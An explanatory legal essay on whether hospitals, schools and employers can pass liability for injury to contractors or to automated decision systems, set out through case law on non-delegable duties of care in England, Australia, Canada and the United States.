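# Can a legal duty of care be handed off to an automated decision system?

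## What is a non-delegable duty of care?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure a particular person or class of people. Hospitals owe one to their patients, employers to their workers, and carriers such as airlines and railways to their passengers. These organisations have long hired outsiders to do part of the work that the duty covers, and courts have had to decide whether the legal responsibility passes to the outsider. For a limited group of duties, which lawyers call non-delegable, the responsibility stays with the organisation.

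Organisations now also give such work to automated decision systems, which are software that makes or shapes decisions about people using anything from fixed rules to machine learning. A hospital may use one to read scans, and a warehouse may use one to set the pace of work. The organisation that uses the system is its deployer, and the one that builds or supplies it is its developer. Judges made the rules on non-delegable duties with human contractors in mind, and those rules are the starting point for asking what a deployer can hand off.

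### Negligence, contractors and employees

Most claims for accidental injury in England, Australia, Canada and the United States are brought in negligence, which is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The injured person, called the claimant, must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by failing to take the care it required, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

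In New South Wales, statute partly governs the tests for breach and causation, which the High Court of Australia set out in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church for the Diocese* (2026). Failing to take a precaution is negligent only if the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution. The court weighs the probability and seriousness of the harm against the burden of the precaution and the social value of the activity. For causation, the negligence must have been a necessary condition of the harm, and it must be appropriate for the defendant's liability to extend to that harm.

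In the leading judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), Lord Sumption said that English negligence law is generally based on fault, so a defendant is not ordinarily liable for what other people do or fail to do. An independent contractor works for someone else without being an employee or in a position close to one. *Liability for Independent Contractors* (Glanville Williams, 1956) lists examples from builders and barbers to airlines and doctors with private patients. Whoever hires a contractor must choose with reasonable care. If the hirer does so and the contractor then carelessly injures somebody, the fault is therefore the contractor's, and the injured person can sue the contractor but not the hirer.

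The main exception is vicarious liability, which makes one person, typically an employer, liable without fault for a wrong committed by another, typically an employee. The employee must have committed the wrong in the course of the employment. English courts also apply vicarious liability to relationships that closely resemble employment, such as that between a Catholic teaching order and its brothers. The High Court of Australia required actual employment in *Bird v DP* (2024), and accepted that the result could be called harsh. Neither country extends vicarious liability to true independent contractors. Someone injured by an uninsured contractor may therefore be unable to recover damages from anyone, even when the contractor was doing a job that the hirer had promised to do.

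### Giving away the work and keeping the duty

A non-delegable duty of care is a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. Hiring someone else, called the delegate, to do the work does not end the duty-holder's liability.

Someone with an ordinary duty of care can perform it by choosing a competent contractor, but someone with a non-delegable duty has performed it only if the contractor actually takes care. The duty-holder is still free to delegate the work and usually does. Murphy (2007), in *The Liability Bases of Common Law Non-Delegable Duties*, quotes Lord Hailsham's explanation, from a 1987 case about an employer, that the duty-holder may delegate but cannot escape liability if the delegate performs the duty badly. Justice Edelman called the label a "misnomer" in *AA* because nobody can get rid of any duty in tort by passing it to someone else, and Williams had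 said much the same in 1956.

The distinction comes from Victorian disputes between neighbours. In *Dalton v Angus* (1881), a contractor's works on the defendant's land had removed the support on which the neighbouring property rested. Lord Blackburn accepted as settled that a person who employs a contractor is not liable for the contractor's incidental carelessness. But he said that someone who has work done that carries a duty "cannot escape from the responsibility attaching on him of seeing that duty ...". The landowner could bargain for an indemnity, a promise by the contractor to reimburse him, but this would not affect the neighbour's claim.

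Two years later, in *Hughes v Percival* (1883), Lord Blackburn applied the idea to a duty of care. A builder working on the defendant's house cut carelessly into the wall it shared with the house next door, and both houses partly collapsed. Lord Blackburn thought the defendant had to see that the builders used reasonable skill and care, but did not have to guarantee that the neighbour's wall would not be damaged. That is more than an ordinary duty to be careful and less than a guarantee of safety, and courts still describe non-delegable duties in those terms.

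### *Woodland v Essex County Council*

The modern English statement of the non-delegable duty of care comes from a case about a school swimming lesson. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl from a junior school in Essex went with her class to a public pool in Basildon. A swimming teacher took her group while a lifeguard attended. The girl got into difficulty in the water and survived with a serious brain injury caused by lack of oxygen. The council responsible for the school did not employ the teacher or the lifeguard. A sole trader, who had a contract with the council to provide swimming lessons, supplied both.

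The girl's lawyers argued that the council owed her a non-delegable duty and was liable if either woman had been careless. The trial judge struck out that argument before hearing evidence, and a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed. All five judges of the UK Supreme Court voted to restore it. They decided only that the council owed such a duty on the facts alleged, and left the question of whether anyone had been careless to a later trial.

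Lord Sumption sorted the English cases into two categories. The first covers contractors who dig up a road or leave an obstruction in a public place, and "extra-hazardous" operations more generally. He found the distinctions in these cases arbitrary and suggested that they might need re-examination, but left them alone because the case before him was about teaching children to swim, which is not hazardous in that sense. The second category depends on a relationship between the defendant and the claimant that existed before anything went wrong. That relationship gives the defendant a positive duty to protect the claimant, not just to avoid injuring them, and the duty is personal to the defendant whoever does the work.

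He gave this second category five defining features:

1. The claimant is especially vulnerable, or relies to an unusual degree on the defendant to be kept safe from injury. Patients and children qualify, and Lord Sumption thought that prisoners and people living in care homes probably would too.
2. The earlier relationship places the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and a court can infer from it that the defendant took on a positive duty of protection. Some control over the claimant usually goes with this. A school has a great deal.
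3. The claimant has no say in whether the defendant performs the duty in person, through employees or through outsiders. Neither the girl nor her parents chose the swimming firm.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty, and the delegate exercises the defendant's care of the claimant, with the control that goes with it, in carrying the function out. Swimming was part of the curriculum, and during the lesson the teacher had charge of the children.
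5. The delegate was careless in performing that very function. Carelessness in some side matter does not count.

The fourth feature excludes many cases. Lord Sumption approved a 1980 decision in favour of an education authority that had hired a taxi firm to drive children to school, because the authority's duty was only to arrange and pay for transport. He also approved the outcome of a case that the Ministry of Defence won, in which the army had arranged hospital treatment for soldiers and their families but had not undertaken to provide it. A school would not be liable for the negligence of a museum that its pupils visit, since the museum's staff do not take over control of the children.

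Three reasons for the doctrine recur in the judgments: the claimant is vulnerable, the defendant has control, and the defendant has assumed responsibility. For the second category, Lord Sumption looked for control over the claimant. He rejected an earlier English judge's suggestion that the defendant must control the place where the injury happens, because the duty matters most when the defendant does not control the work. Courts infer assumed responsibility from the relationship, so it does not require a spoken promise. On this point, both Lord Sumption and the Australian judges relied on *Kondis*, a 1984 Australian case about an employer.

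Lady Hale agreed and added an argument from fairness. She imagined three girls hurt in equally careless swimming lessons. Amelia's expensive private school buys in its lessons, Belinda's school uses swimming staff employed by the local authority, and Clara's small state-funded school hires a contractor. Amelia can sue her school under the contract her parents pay for, and Belinda can rely on vicarious liability. Without a non-delegable duty, only Clara would have no claim against her school, for reasons that ordinary people would find baffling. Lord Sumption noted that school staff used to do most of the work that schools now contract out, so the duty largely preserves a liability that schools already had.

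### Deliberate wrongs: *AA v Trustees*

The standard breach of a non-delegable duty is carelessness by a contractor. In *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), a majority of the High Court of Australia held that a delegate's intentional crime could not breach such a duty. The court overturned that ruling in February 2026.

The claimant, whom the courts call AA, was 13 in 1969, when a Catholic priest who taught scripture at his state high school invited him to the presbytery, the priest's house, and sexually assaulted him there several times. AA sued the Diocese of Maitland-Newcastle in 2024 and won $636,480 at trial, mainly because the judge found the diocese vicariously liable. That finding failed after *Bird v DP* confined vicarious liability to employment. The Court of Appeal of New South Wales also found that the diocese had owed AA no ordinary duty of care, and it applied *Lepore* to his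 claim that the diocese had owed him a non-delegable duty.

Five of the seven High Court judges decided for AA. Three of them wrote jointly that the diocese had a duty to ensure that reasonable care was taken to protect a child from foreseeable injury while the child was under a priest's care, supervision or control because the priest was purportedly performing a priest's functions. They reasoned from the settled duty of schools. Like a school, a diocese placed adults in authority over children for its own purposes, and parents had no say in choosing or supervising those adults.

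The majority thought *Lepore* had produced incoherent results on intentional wrongs. Justice Gordon pointed out that an institution would be liable if its delegate carelessly let a stranger abuse a child, but not if the delegate committed the abuse. English judges had already taken the same view. In a UK Supreme Court case about foster care, Lord Reed could not accept that a deliberate wrong never breaches a non-delegable duty.

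The majority in the earlier *Lepore* case had feared that the duty would turn institutions into insurers. In paragraph 30 of the joint reasons, the three judges responded that a duty-holder can be liable without personal fault, but only if the duty-holder or the delegate has failed to take reasonable care. A deliberate assault is always such a failure. A pupil who falls in the playground while everyone is taking reasonable care has no claim.

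The duty-holder's own good conduct, by contrast, is no defence. Justice Gordon found for AA even though he had not proved any carelessness by the diocese itself. The diocese argued that the precautions AA had listed might not have stopped the priest, but under the joint reasons this was irrelevant, because the relevant failure was the priest's. The diocese did benefit from being liable for breaching its own duty rather than for the priest's assault. The statutory caps on damages do not cover a person's own sexual assault, but they did cover the diocese's failure to ensure care, and the award fell to $335,960.

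Lawyers disagree on whether to call this strict liability. Foster (2026), an Australian law professor writing about the case, describes the non-delegable duty as one of the common law's tools for imposing strict liability. *Non-delegable duty expanded*, a commentary by the law firm Lander & Rogers, calls it "quasi-strict". Murphy had argued years earlier that the doctrine determines who bears the duty and does not change the standard of care. If strict liability means liability that does not depend on anyone having been careless, paragraph 30 supports Murphy, because it requires somebody to be at fault, though not necessarily the duty-holder. That requirement is hard to apply to software because, on the usual view, only a person can fall short of reasonable care. A claimant injured by a program would still have to identify a careless person at the deployer, the developer or a contractor.

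### The American list

Courts in the United States work from a list of exceptions to the ordinary rule that a hirer is not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. The list appears in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the states' common law that state courts may adopt. Its publisher, the American Law Institute, is a private body of judges, practitioners and academics. The exceptions include work that carries a peculiar risk unless someone takes special precautions, work on highways and in other public places, a landlord's repairs, precautions required by statute or safety regulation, the upkeep of premises open to the public for business, activities that the hirer may carry on only under a public franchise, abnormally dangerous activities, and services that people accept in the reasonable belief that the hirer is providing them. The *Restatement (Third)*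 (2012) keeps the same structure. Both treat the hirer's liability as vicarious, whereas English and Australian judges regard a breach of a non-delegable duty as the duty-holder's own wrong.

### Does the doctrine explain when it applies?

Glanville Williams complained in a 1956 article, quoted by Murphy, that the cases were "decided on no rational grounds" and turned on whether a judge happened to like the language of non-delegable duty. He also objected on policy grounds that the person at fault should pay, that contractors are often richer than those who hire them, and that the occasional insolvent contractor does not justify such complicated rules.

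Lord Sumption called the first complaint unfair. He said the early judges may not have spelled out a test, but the facts they were discussing made it reasonably clear why the duty was non-delegable, and the Australian cases had since worked out the reasons. Lady Hale answered the policy objection. She said the argument based on the contractor's wealth has lost its force, because large organisations now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Nor did she see a problem with giving the claimant two parties to sue, since vicarious liability has the same effect.

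The reply on policy is the stronger of the two. On the first point, Lord Sumption acknowledged that English law has no single theory of when or why non-delegable duties arise, and his five features do not explain the hazard cases. The features also require judgement, because reasonable lawyers can disagree about who is "especially" vulnerable and which functions are "integral". Lady Hale warned against reading them like a statute and expected courts to settle the boundaries case by case. The Canadian Chief Justice, Beverley McLachlin, wrote in 2003 that there is no single common law concept of non-delegable duty.

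Lord Sumption compared the duty-holder to a business that contracts to do a job carefully and is responsible for whoever does it. Jonathan Morgan (2015), in *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort*, finds this comparison with contract unconvincing and thinks "assumption of responsibility" does not help. He sees a real case for making organisations liable for their contractors now that they outsource so much, but he wants courts to treat this openly as an extension of vicarious liability. The courts have not imposed such a general liability. Lord Sumption wanted "to prevent the exception from eating up the rule", and it would abolish the rule.

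### A worked example: the misread scan

Suppose a clinic sends its patients' scans to an outside firm. One of the firm's radiologists misses a tumour that a competent radiologist would have reported. The patient starts treatment months late and is harmed by the delay. The clinic had checked the firm's qualifications and record before hiring it.

Under the ordinary rule, the patient has no claim against the clinic, because it took reasonable care in choosing the firm. The radiologist owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and the firm is vicariously liable as the radiologist's employer. The clinic is not vicariously liable, because neither the firm nor the radiologist is its employee.

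Under a non-delegable duty, the clinic is probably liable as well. The claimant is a patient, was in the clinic's care before anyone read the scan, and had no say in who read it. Reading the scan was part of the diagnosis that the clinic had undertaken to provide, and the mistake was made in the reading itself. The clinic's best argument is on the fourth feature, because a radiologist who looks at images in another building never has charge of the patient as the swimming teacher had charge of the children. The patient would answer that diagnosis is itself part of the clinic's care. If the patient wins, the clinic pays and may then try to recover the money from the firm.

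Small changes in the facts move the clinic's liability from one rule to another:

| What happened | Clinic's own carelessness | Vicarious liability | Non-delegable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reader careless, clinic chose the firm well | Not liable | Not liable | Probably liable |
| Outside reader careless, clinic hired an unqualified firm without checking | Liable, if a proper check would have avoided the error | Not liable | Liable |
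| Careless reader is the clinic's own employee | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Reader careful, and no competent reader would have seen the tumour | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

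## When is a hospital liable for outside doctors, laboratories and suppliers?

The clinic with the misread scan was probably liable because it had undertaken to diagnose its patient and had given part of that work to somebody else. English judges took about seventy years to settle that hospitals are liable on this basis. At first they doubted whether a hospital could be liable even for the medical staff it employed.

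### From *Gold* to *Woodland*

Lawyers used to explain vicarious liability by the employer's control over how employees did their work. Hospital governors could not tell a radiographer how to use a professional skill, so a hospital could argue that it was not liable for a radiographer's mistakes. In *Gold v Essex County Council* (1942), the Court of Appeal rejected that argument and held a council-run hospital vicariously liable for a radiographer it employed. Lord Greene added a broader reason, which the UK Supreme Court later quoted in *Woodland*. He said that a court should first work out what obligation the hospital had taken on towards the patient. If the hospital had undertaken to treat the patient, it could not escape liability by using someone else to do so. He said this applied whether or not the patient was paying, and whether or not the governors could have done the work themselves.

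Lord Justice Denning reasoned similarly in *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), which also concerned employed medical staff. He thought a hospital that selects and pays a doctor is liable for the doctor's careless treatment, whatever kind of contract the doctor has. The kind of contract mattered only for "collateral or casual" carelessness that was not part of the treatment. The other two judges decided the case on ordinary vicarious liability, so Denning's reasoning did not bind later courts.

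This remained a minority view, though it had influential supporters. In 1995 Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a hospital could breach its own duty through the carelessness of a staff member who personally owed the patient no duty. That could matter in a claim about software, because a hospital engineer who configures a diagnostic program may owe no duty of care to the patients whose scans it processes.

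In *Woodland*, the Supreme Court finally said that Lord Greene and Lord Justice Denning had identified the right principle. Lady Hale gave the example of a careless nurse. Nobody in the case had seriously suggested that the patient's rights should depend on whether the nurse worked for the hospital or for an agency. Those rights depend on the hospital having undertaken to care for the patient. *Woodland* was about a school, so the judges' comments on hospitals were not strictly necessary to the decision, but later courts have followed them.

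### Care that the army arranged

The principle applies only where the hospital or other defendant has undertaken to provide the care. In June 1998 a British soldier's wife gave birth in a German hospital, and the obstetrician's carelessness left the baby, known as A, with permanent brain damage. The Ministry of Defence had run military hospitals in Germany until 1996. It then contracted with a London NHS trust, which bought hospital care for service families from German providers.

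According to the Law Gazette's *Tort*, the trial judge held in 2003 that the ministry had to give families access to an appropriate system of hospital care, and that the trust had to take reasonable care in choosing the German hospitals and managing their contracts. Neither had to ensure that the German doctors took care, so the family had to sue in Germany.

On appeal, the family argued that the ministry had owed a non-delegable duty while it ran the hospitals and could not end that duty by closing them. According to a summary of the appeal, *A v Ministry of Defence; Re A (A Child)*, Lord Phillips saw strong policy reasons for making a hospital responsible for the treatment it offers. But any such duty would last only as long as the ministry itself undertook the care.

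An organisation with a non-delegable duty therefore cannot pass on responsibility for a service it provides, but it can stop providing the service. The distinction may mean little to the patient. A British midwife told A's mother that she would go to a German hospital, where the mother had no more influence over the obstetrician's work than she would have had in a military hospital. In *Woodland*, Lord Sumption nevertheless approved the result in A's case.

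### An outside laboratory's mistake

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Farraj & Anor v King's Healthcare NHS Trust (KCH) & Ors* (2009) is the leading English authority on outsourced diagnostic work. Mr and Mrs Farraj, a Jordanian couple, both carried the gene for beta thalassaemia major, a disabling inherited blood disorder. In May 1995, when Mrs Farraj was about 11 weeks pregnant, doctors took a tissue sample for a DNA test on the foetus. The couple intended to end the pregnancy if the test was positive. Their obstetrician in Amman sent the sample to King's, a London hospital, which was to charge £580 for the tests.

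The sample was very small and bloodstained. King's had no laboratory that could separate foetal cells from the mother's and grow them, so it sent the sample to CSL, an independent laboratory. The CSL technician doubted whether the sample contained any foetal tissue but grew the cells anyway, and nobody told King's about her doubts. King's tested the cells and reported that the foetus did not have the disease. The cells had probably come from Mrs Farraj, and the baby had the disease.

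The trial judge found both organisations careless. He made King's bear a third of the damages because its consultant should have asked CSL whether the sample was reliable. The Court of Appeal disagreed because King's had relied on a long-standing practice under which CSL would report any doubts, and CSL's owner accepted that this was CSL's job. Lord Justice Sedley placed the whole responsibility on CSL. He added that the parents might have had a legitimate complaint if King's had not used a laboratory of that kind.

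The parents also argued that King's had a non-delegable duty and was therefore liable for CSL's mistake. Lord Justice Dyson assumed, without deciding, that hospitals generally owe such a duty to the patients they treat, but held that King's did not owe one to the Farrajs. Mrs Farraj was a patient of the hospital in Amman, and there was no evidence that the couple knew the sample had gone to London. King's was doing work that any specialist testing house could have done. He compared King's to a developer who sends concrete to a reputable laboratory for analysis. If the laboratory makes a careless mistake and the building collapses, the developer is not liable for that mistake.

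Dyson also rejected two arguments that patients are likely to make. The parents said they had expected the hospital to be responsible, but he replied that a duty cannot depend on expectations that vary from one patient to the next. They also pointed to the disastrous consequences of an error, and he replied that a building collapse is disastrous too, yet the developer would still not be liable.

*Farraj* gives a hospital that buys diagnostic analysis less protection than it first appears to. King's was acting as a laboratory for another hospital's patient. Dyson accepted that the duty would cover tests done in a hospital on a patient admitted for treatment, because the tests would be part of the treatment. He did not discuss a hospital that sends its own patient's sample elsewhere, but the same reason applies wherever the sample is analysed. Lord Sumption later explained *Farraj* on the ground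 that the patient was not in the hospital's custody or care, and he did not think control of the place was essential. A hospital that sends its own patients' scans to an outside reader, or uploads them to a developer's diagnostic software, is therefore in a weaker position than King's was.

Under the ruling on its own conduct, King's could take silence from CSL as a good sign because both sides understood that CSL would report problems. A hospital could make the same argument about a diagnostic program only if it had good reason to believe that the program flags its unreliable results.

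### The dental practice owner

The Court of Appeal decided *Iris Hughes v Rajendra Rattan* (2022) after *Woodland*. Mrs Hughes was suing Dr Rattan, the owner of a dental practice in Kent, over NHS treatment at the practice, although he had never treated her himself. Three of the dentists she blamed were self-employed associates who had complete clinical control over her treatment, held their own insurance and were free to work elsewhere. Dr Rattan's lawyer argued that he too had only arranged treatment, because the practice had dealt with her only as an administrator, booking her appointments with the dentists who provided the care.

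The court found that Mrs Hughes was Dr Rattan's patient, and Lord Justice Bean relied heavily on the paperwork. Before each course of NHS treatment she had to sign a plan that named Dr Rattan as the provider and mentioned no other dentist. Dr Rattan had contracted with the local NHS body to provide dental services, and it paid him whoever did the work. His agreements with the associates barred them, for a time after they left, from treating any "patient of the Practice" nearby, including people they had never met. He could not easily deny that the patients were his when one of them alleged an injury, because he had claimed them as his own for business purposes.

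The court also clarified two of Lord Sumption's five features. Anyone a dentist treats counts as a patient and does not have to prove any special vulnerability. A patient has no control over how the practice performs its duty, even if they can ask for a particular dentist or go to a different practice. The court left open whether the duty protects somebody who only receives advice in a consultation, which could matter to a person who gets an automated assessment from a hospital but no treatment.

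Dr Rattan was not vicariously liable for the associates, as the Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Hughes v Rattan [2022] EWCA Civ 107* (2022) reports, so he was answerable for their work because of his non-delegable duty. The court had not yet tried whether any of the associates had been careless. If they had, Dr Rattan had a contractual right to an indemnity from each of them.

### Private patients and the small print

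A private hospital can use its contract with the patient to limit what it undertakes. The High Court case *James Donald Bartolomucci v Circle Health Group Limited* (2025) concerned a 19-year-old American who had a hip operation at a private hospital in Birmingham in 2015 and suffered a catastrophic brain injury. The fixed price of £14,220 included the "consultants' operating fees". Under the hospital's terms, however, the consultants were self-employed and provided services "direct to the patient", and the hospital usually collected their fees as their agent.

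For the hearing, the hospital agreed that the court should assume the surgeon, the anaesthetist or both had been negligent, though the surgeon denied negligence. The judge held that the hospital was not liable in contract for either of them, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *Court considers contractual liability for private hospital treatment*. That left the family to pursue the consultants directly, but the anaesthetist had come off the medical register and apparently moved abroad.

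The claim was in contract, so the judge was not ruling on a non-delegable duty in tort. The outcome is still hard to reconcile with *Woodland*, where Lord Sumption saw no good reason for patients' rights to differ just because one had paid. On these terms, the paying patient probably had less protection than an NHS patient would have.

### Ontario, Alaska and Washington

Canadian and American courts have disagreed about whether hospitals owe a non-delegable duty. In *Yepremian v Scarborough General Hospital* (1980), a specialist who practised at the hospital but was not its employee treated a young diabetic man carelessly. The patient had a cardiac arrest and suffered brain damage. The Ontario Court of Appeal held by three to two that the hospital was not liable. The majority thought the legislature should decide whether to make hospitals responsible for independent specialists.

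The Supreme Court of Alaska took the opposite view of emergency care in *Jackson v Power* (1987). A 16-year-old who lost both kidneys after falling from a cliff alleged that an emergency doctor, an independent contractor, had failed to order tests that would have revealed the damage to them. The court held that a general hospital has a non-delegable duty to provide careful treatment in its emergency room. The state's licensing rules required the hospital to provide emergency doctors, and people who come to an emergency room are seeking help from the hospital rather than from a particular doctor.

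Many other American courts rely on apparent agency, also called ostensible agency. Under this rule, a hospital is liable for a contractor whom it presented as its own doctor, if the patient relied on that impression. In *Popovich v Allina Health System* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied a version for emergencies, which requires that the hospital held itself out as a provider of emergency care and that the patient looked to the hospital, not to a particular doctor, for that care. Apparent agency would be of little use against a program running in the background, because the patient would still need to find a careless person whom the hospital had presented as its own.

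The choice between the two rules decided *Estate of Essex v. Grant County Pub. Hosp. Dist. No. 1* (2024), an appeal in the Washington Supreme Court. Cindy Essex went to an emergency room with unbearable shoulder pain. An emergency doctor and a radiologist, both independent contractors, failed to diagnose necrotising fasciitis, an aggressive soft-tissue infection, and she died less than 24 hours after arriving. Essex had arrived incoherent, so her mother signed a consent form warning that the doctors might be independent contractors. Such a warning can help a hospital argue that it never presented the doctors as its own.

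A lower court had held that ostensible agency was the only way to make the hospital liable for the contractors. The Supreme Court disagreed and found a non-delegable duty in the state's hospital regulations. A Washington hospital does not have to offer emergency services, but if it does, it must set the standards of care, define staff qualifications, oversee the staff and give all patients access to "safe and appropriate care". The hospital can use contractors to meet these requirements, but it remains liable if they are careless. The ruling covers emergency services and rests on one state's regulations, so it does not settle whether hospitals are liable for contractors in other states or in routine surgery.

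The court applied the same reasoning to the radiologist as to the doctor at the bedside. The radiologist's job was to interpret the scans, and an AI tool that interprets emergency scans would do the same part of the hospital's work.

### Choosing, maintaining and supervising equipment

A hospital can also breach its own duties through its management, even if every outside doctor was careful. American lawyers call this corporate negligence. In *Essex*, the Washington court described the doctrine as a non-delegable duty that the hospital owes directly to the patient, separate from its liability for contractors. The hospital must do what an average, competent health care facility would do in similar circumstances.

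The *Essex* estate claimed that the hospital had trained and supervised its nurses badly. Cindy Essex's pain had returned to ten out of ten while she waited for a transfer, and apparently no nurse told the doctor. The hospital replied that corporate negligence covered only a few matters, such as incompetent staff, though it accepted that the supply of equipment was one of them. The court rejected the hospital's narrow view and found enough evidence for the claim to continue.

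English law has a similar duty. In *Robertson v Nottingham Health Authority*, which the Court of Appeal discussed in *Farraj*, Lord Justice Brooke said that a health authority has a non-delegable duty to establish a proper system of care and to provide competent staff and safe equipment and premises. He did not need to go that far to decide the case. He applied the rule that a patient injured by a negligent breakdown in the hospital's systems for passing on information should not lose merely because no identifiable person is to blame. If a program correctly flagged a dangerous scan but the alert reached nobody because the hospital had set up its messaging badly, the patient could rely on that rule without identifying who made the mistake.

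American courts usually do not hold a hospital strictly liable for defective equipment. In *Cafazzo v Central Medical Health Services* (1995), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to do so over a jaw implant, because a hospital mainly provides medical services and is not in the business of selling devices. A patient harmed by a hidden defect must normally sue the manufacturer, but the hospital is liable if it was careless in choosing or maintaining the device or in deciding who could use it.

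A hospital needs to know the risks to make those decisions. In *Taylor v Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the surgeon who used it. A hospital that has received such a warning will find it harder to claim later that it could not have known of the danger.

For clinical software, the same duties would mean checking that a program works for the hospital's own patients, monitoring its performance and withdrawing it if it fails. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports similar advice from Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and medicine, who was presenting work with Neel Guha. She told hospitals to ask how likely a tool is to be wrong and how serious the error could be, to monitor the riskiest tools most closely, and to record which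 version of a model they are running. Without that record, patients and hospitals may be unable to find out later what produced a particular result.

Mello also predicted that a poorly performing tool that nobody can explain may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers will struggle to prove that the opaque tool caused the harm. A non-delegable duty does not remove this problem, because the patient must still prove causation.

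### Did the hospital undertake to provide this, or only to arrange it?

When a hospital sends work outside, an English court will ask whether the hospital had a duty to perform the function with care or only a duty to arrange for someone else to perform it. Lord Reed framed the question this way in *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council*, the foster care case. Under the first duty, the hospital is liable if its delegate is careless. Under the second, it must take care in making and supervising the arrangements.

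Liability can depend on what an institution has undertaken to provide, not just on the type of work. Lady Hale said in *Woodland* that a school would not normally be liable for a careless bus driver, but it might be if it had undertaken to provide the transport and put the driver in charge of the children. In the Australian case *Ellis v Wallsend District Hospital*, reported in 1990, the majority likewise asked what medical services the hospital had undertaken to supply. Justice Kirby, dissenting, thought that, given the "intensely technological nature of modern hospitals", a patient should be able to look to the hospital for compensation when visiting experts make mistakes. His approach would protect more patients, but it would come close to making hospitals liable for everyone who works in them.

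A court will judge what the hospital took on from practical evidence, including who accepted the patient, whose name was on the forms, who kept the records, who was paid and what the patient was told beforehand. In *Hughes* the judges also took account of contracts that the patient had never seen. A court may therefore consider a hospital's agreement with a software developer, but a clause stating that the developer "provides" the analysis is unlikely to decide the matter if everything the patient saw suggested that the hospital was providing it.

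Most diagnostic software that hospitals use on their own patients would count as part of the care they provide. Suppose a hospital admits a woman with chest pain, scans her and runs the images through a developer's program before its doctor tells her the result. She has no dealings with the developer and may not know that the program exists. The hospital has undertaken to diagnose her and has chosen the program as one of the means. If her doctor had instead referred her to a separate online screening company that registered her as its own patient, kept her records and sent her the results itself, the hospital's position would be closer to that of the Ministry of Defence. She would then have to show that the hospital had been careless in choosing or supervising the company.

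## Is an employer liable when a contractor or a machine makes work unsafe?

English and Australian courts give employers a non-delegable duty for their employees' safety, because employers decide what work their employees do, who works alongside them and what tools they use. A hospital can sometimes show that it only arranged a patient's care, but employers have much less room for that argument. The duty makes an employer liable for its contractors' carelessness. In 1959, however, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to extend it to a hidden fault in a tool the employer had bought. Software that sets shifts or the pace of work resembles a contractor in some ways and a tool in others.

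### Competent staff, proper equipment and a safe system of work

Until 1948, British employers were not vicariously liable when one employee carelessly injured another. Judges avoided this rule by holding that some safety duties belonged to the employer personally. The leading case is *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1938). According to isurv's *Wilsons and Clyde Coal Co Ltd v English*, haulage machinery crushed a miner at the end of the day shift before he could reach a refuge. Safe practice was to stop the haulage while the shifts changed.

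The company argued that it had left the working of the mine to a competent manager. The House of Lords rejected this defence. Lord Wright said that an employer must provide competent staff, adequate material, and a proper system of work with effective supervision, and that choosing a good manager was not enough. Lord Macmillan, whom the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Woodland*, accepted that an owner without technical qualifications had to act through somebody who had them, but said "it remains the owner's obligation". An employer that buys a rostering program because its managers cannot do the calculations is in much the same position.

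The courts later extended the duty to cover work done by outside contractors. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging and Reclamation Co Ltd* (1987), Lord Brandon explained that an employer must both devise a safe system of work and operate it. Choosing a competent delegate discharges neither part of the duty. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter reported that Nash employed McDermid as a deckhand on another company's tug in a Swedish fjord. The tug's master, who did not work for Nash, carelessly caused an accident, and Nash was liable.

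The High Court of Australia had reached the same position in *Kondis v State Transport Authority* (1984). Case Judgments' *Anastasios Kondis v State Transport Authority* describes a railway worker who was bending down under a hired crane in March 1975 when a metal rod fell on him. The company that supplied the crane had also supplied its operator. The lawyers argued about vicarious liability, but Justice Mason decided the case on the employer's own duty. He reasoned that if that duty is personal, there is no convincing difference between giving the work to an employee and giving it to a contractor.

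### Casual carelessness

Lord Wright excluded "casual negligence" from the employer's duty, meaning such things as a worker misusing sound equipment, a temporary failure to keep equipment in order, or a casual departure from the system of working. Today the exception matters mainly for contractors, as Lord Justice Denning said of hospitals in *Cassidy*.

It can be hard to tell a casual accident from one caused by an unsafe system of work. According to Legal Help Desk Lawyers' *Kondis v State Transport Authority* (1984), the employer was liable when a rod fell from a crane because the contractor had failed to adopt a safe system of work. A safe system would have kept people out from under the crane.

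Software errors will seldom be casual in this sense. A rostering program applies the same rules to every worker every week, so a bad rule is a fault in the system of work itself. A brief outage, or a contractor's clerk typing in the wrong start time once, is closer to Lord Wright's exception.

### The defective tool

In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), an employer gave an employee a drift, a metal tool struck with a hammer, and a hidden manufacturing fault in it injured him. He won against the manufacturer but lost against his employer. Lord Oliver later explained the decision in a passage that the County Court at Bristol quoted in *Chuhan v Dechert LLP* (2025). The employer only had to take reasonable care to provide a reasonably safe tool, and it had done so by buying from a reputable supplier, since it had no means of discovering the fault.

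*Davie* is difficult to square with *Wilsons*. If the duty to provide proper equipment is non-delegable, one might expect the manufacturer's carelessness to put the employer in breach, as the tug master's did in *McDermid*. In effect, the House of Lords treated the manufacturer as having sold the employer a tool rather than as performing the employer's duty for it. Some Australian judges reason similarly. Hall & Wilcox's *The burden of supervision* describes a claim by a worker who lay down under a loader that had a faulty weld. The judge accepted that the employer owed the worker a non-delegable duty, but held that the duty was not absolute and that the employer could not have known about the weld.

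For software, the outcome may depend on which comparison a court accepts. Suppose a warehouse buys a rostering program, and a programmer's careless mistake lets it ignore the minimum rest between shifts. A driver on four hours' sleep overturns his forklift and breaks a leg. He would compare the developer with the tug master, arguing that his employer had to devise a safe system of work, including working hours, and left the hours to the developer. The employer would compare the developer with the maker of the drift, who sold a finished product and never took charge of anybody's employees.

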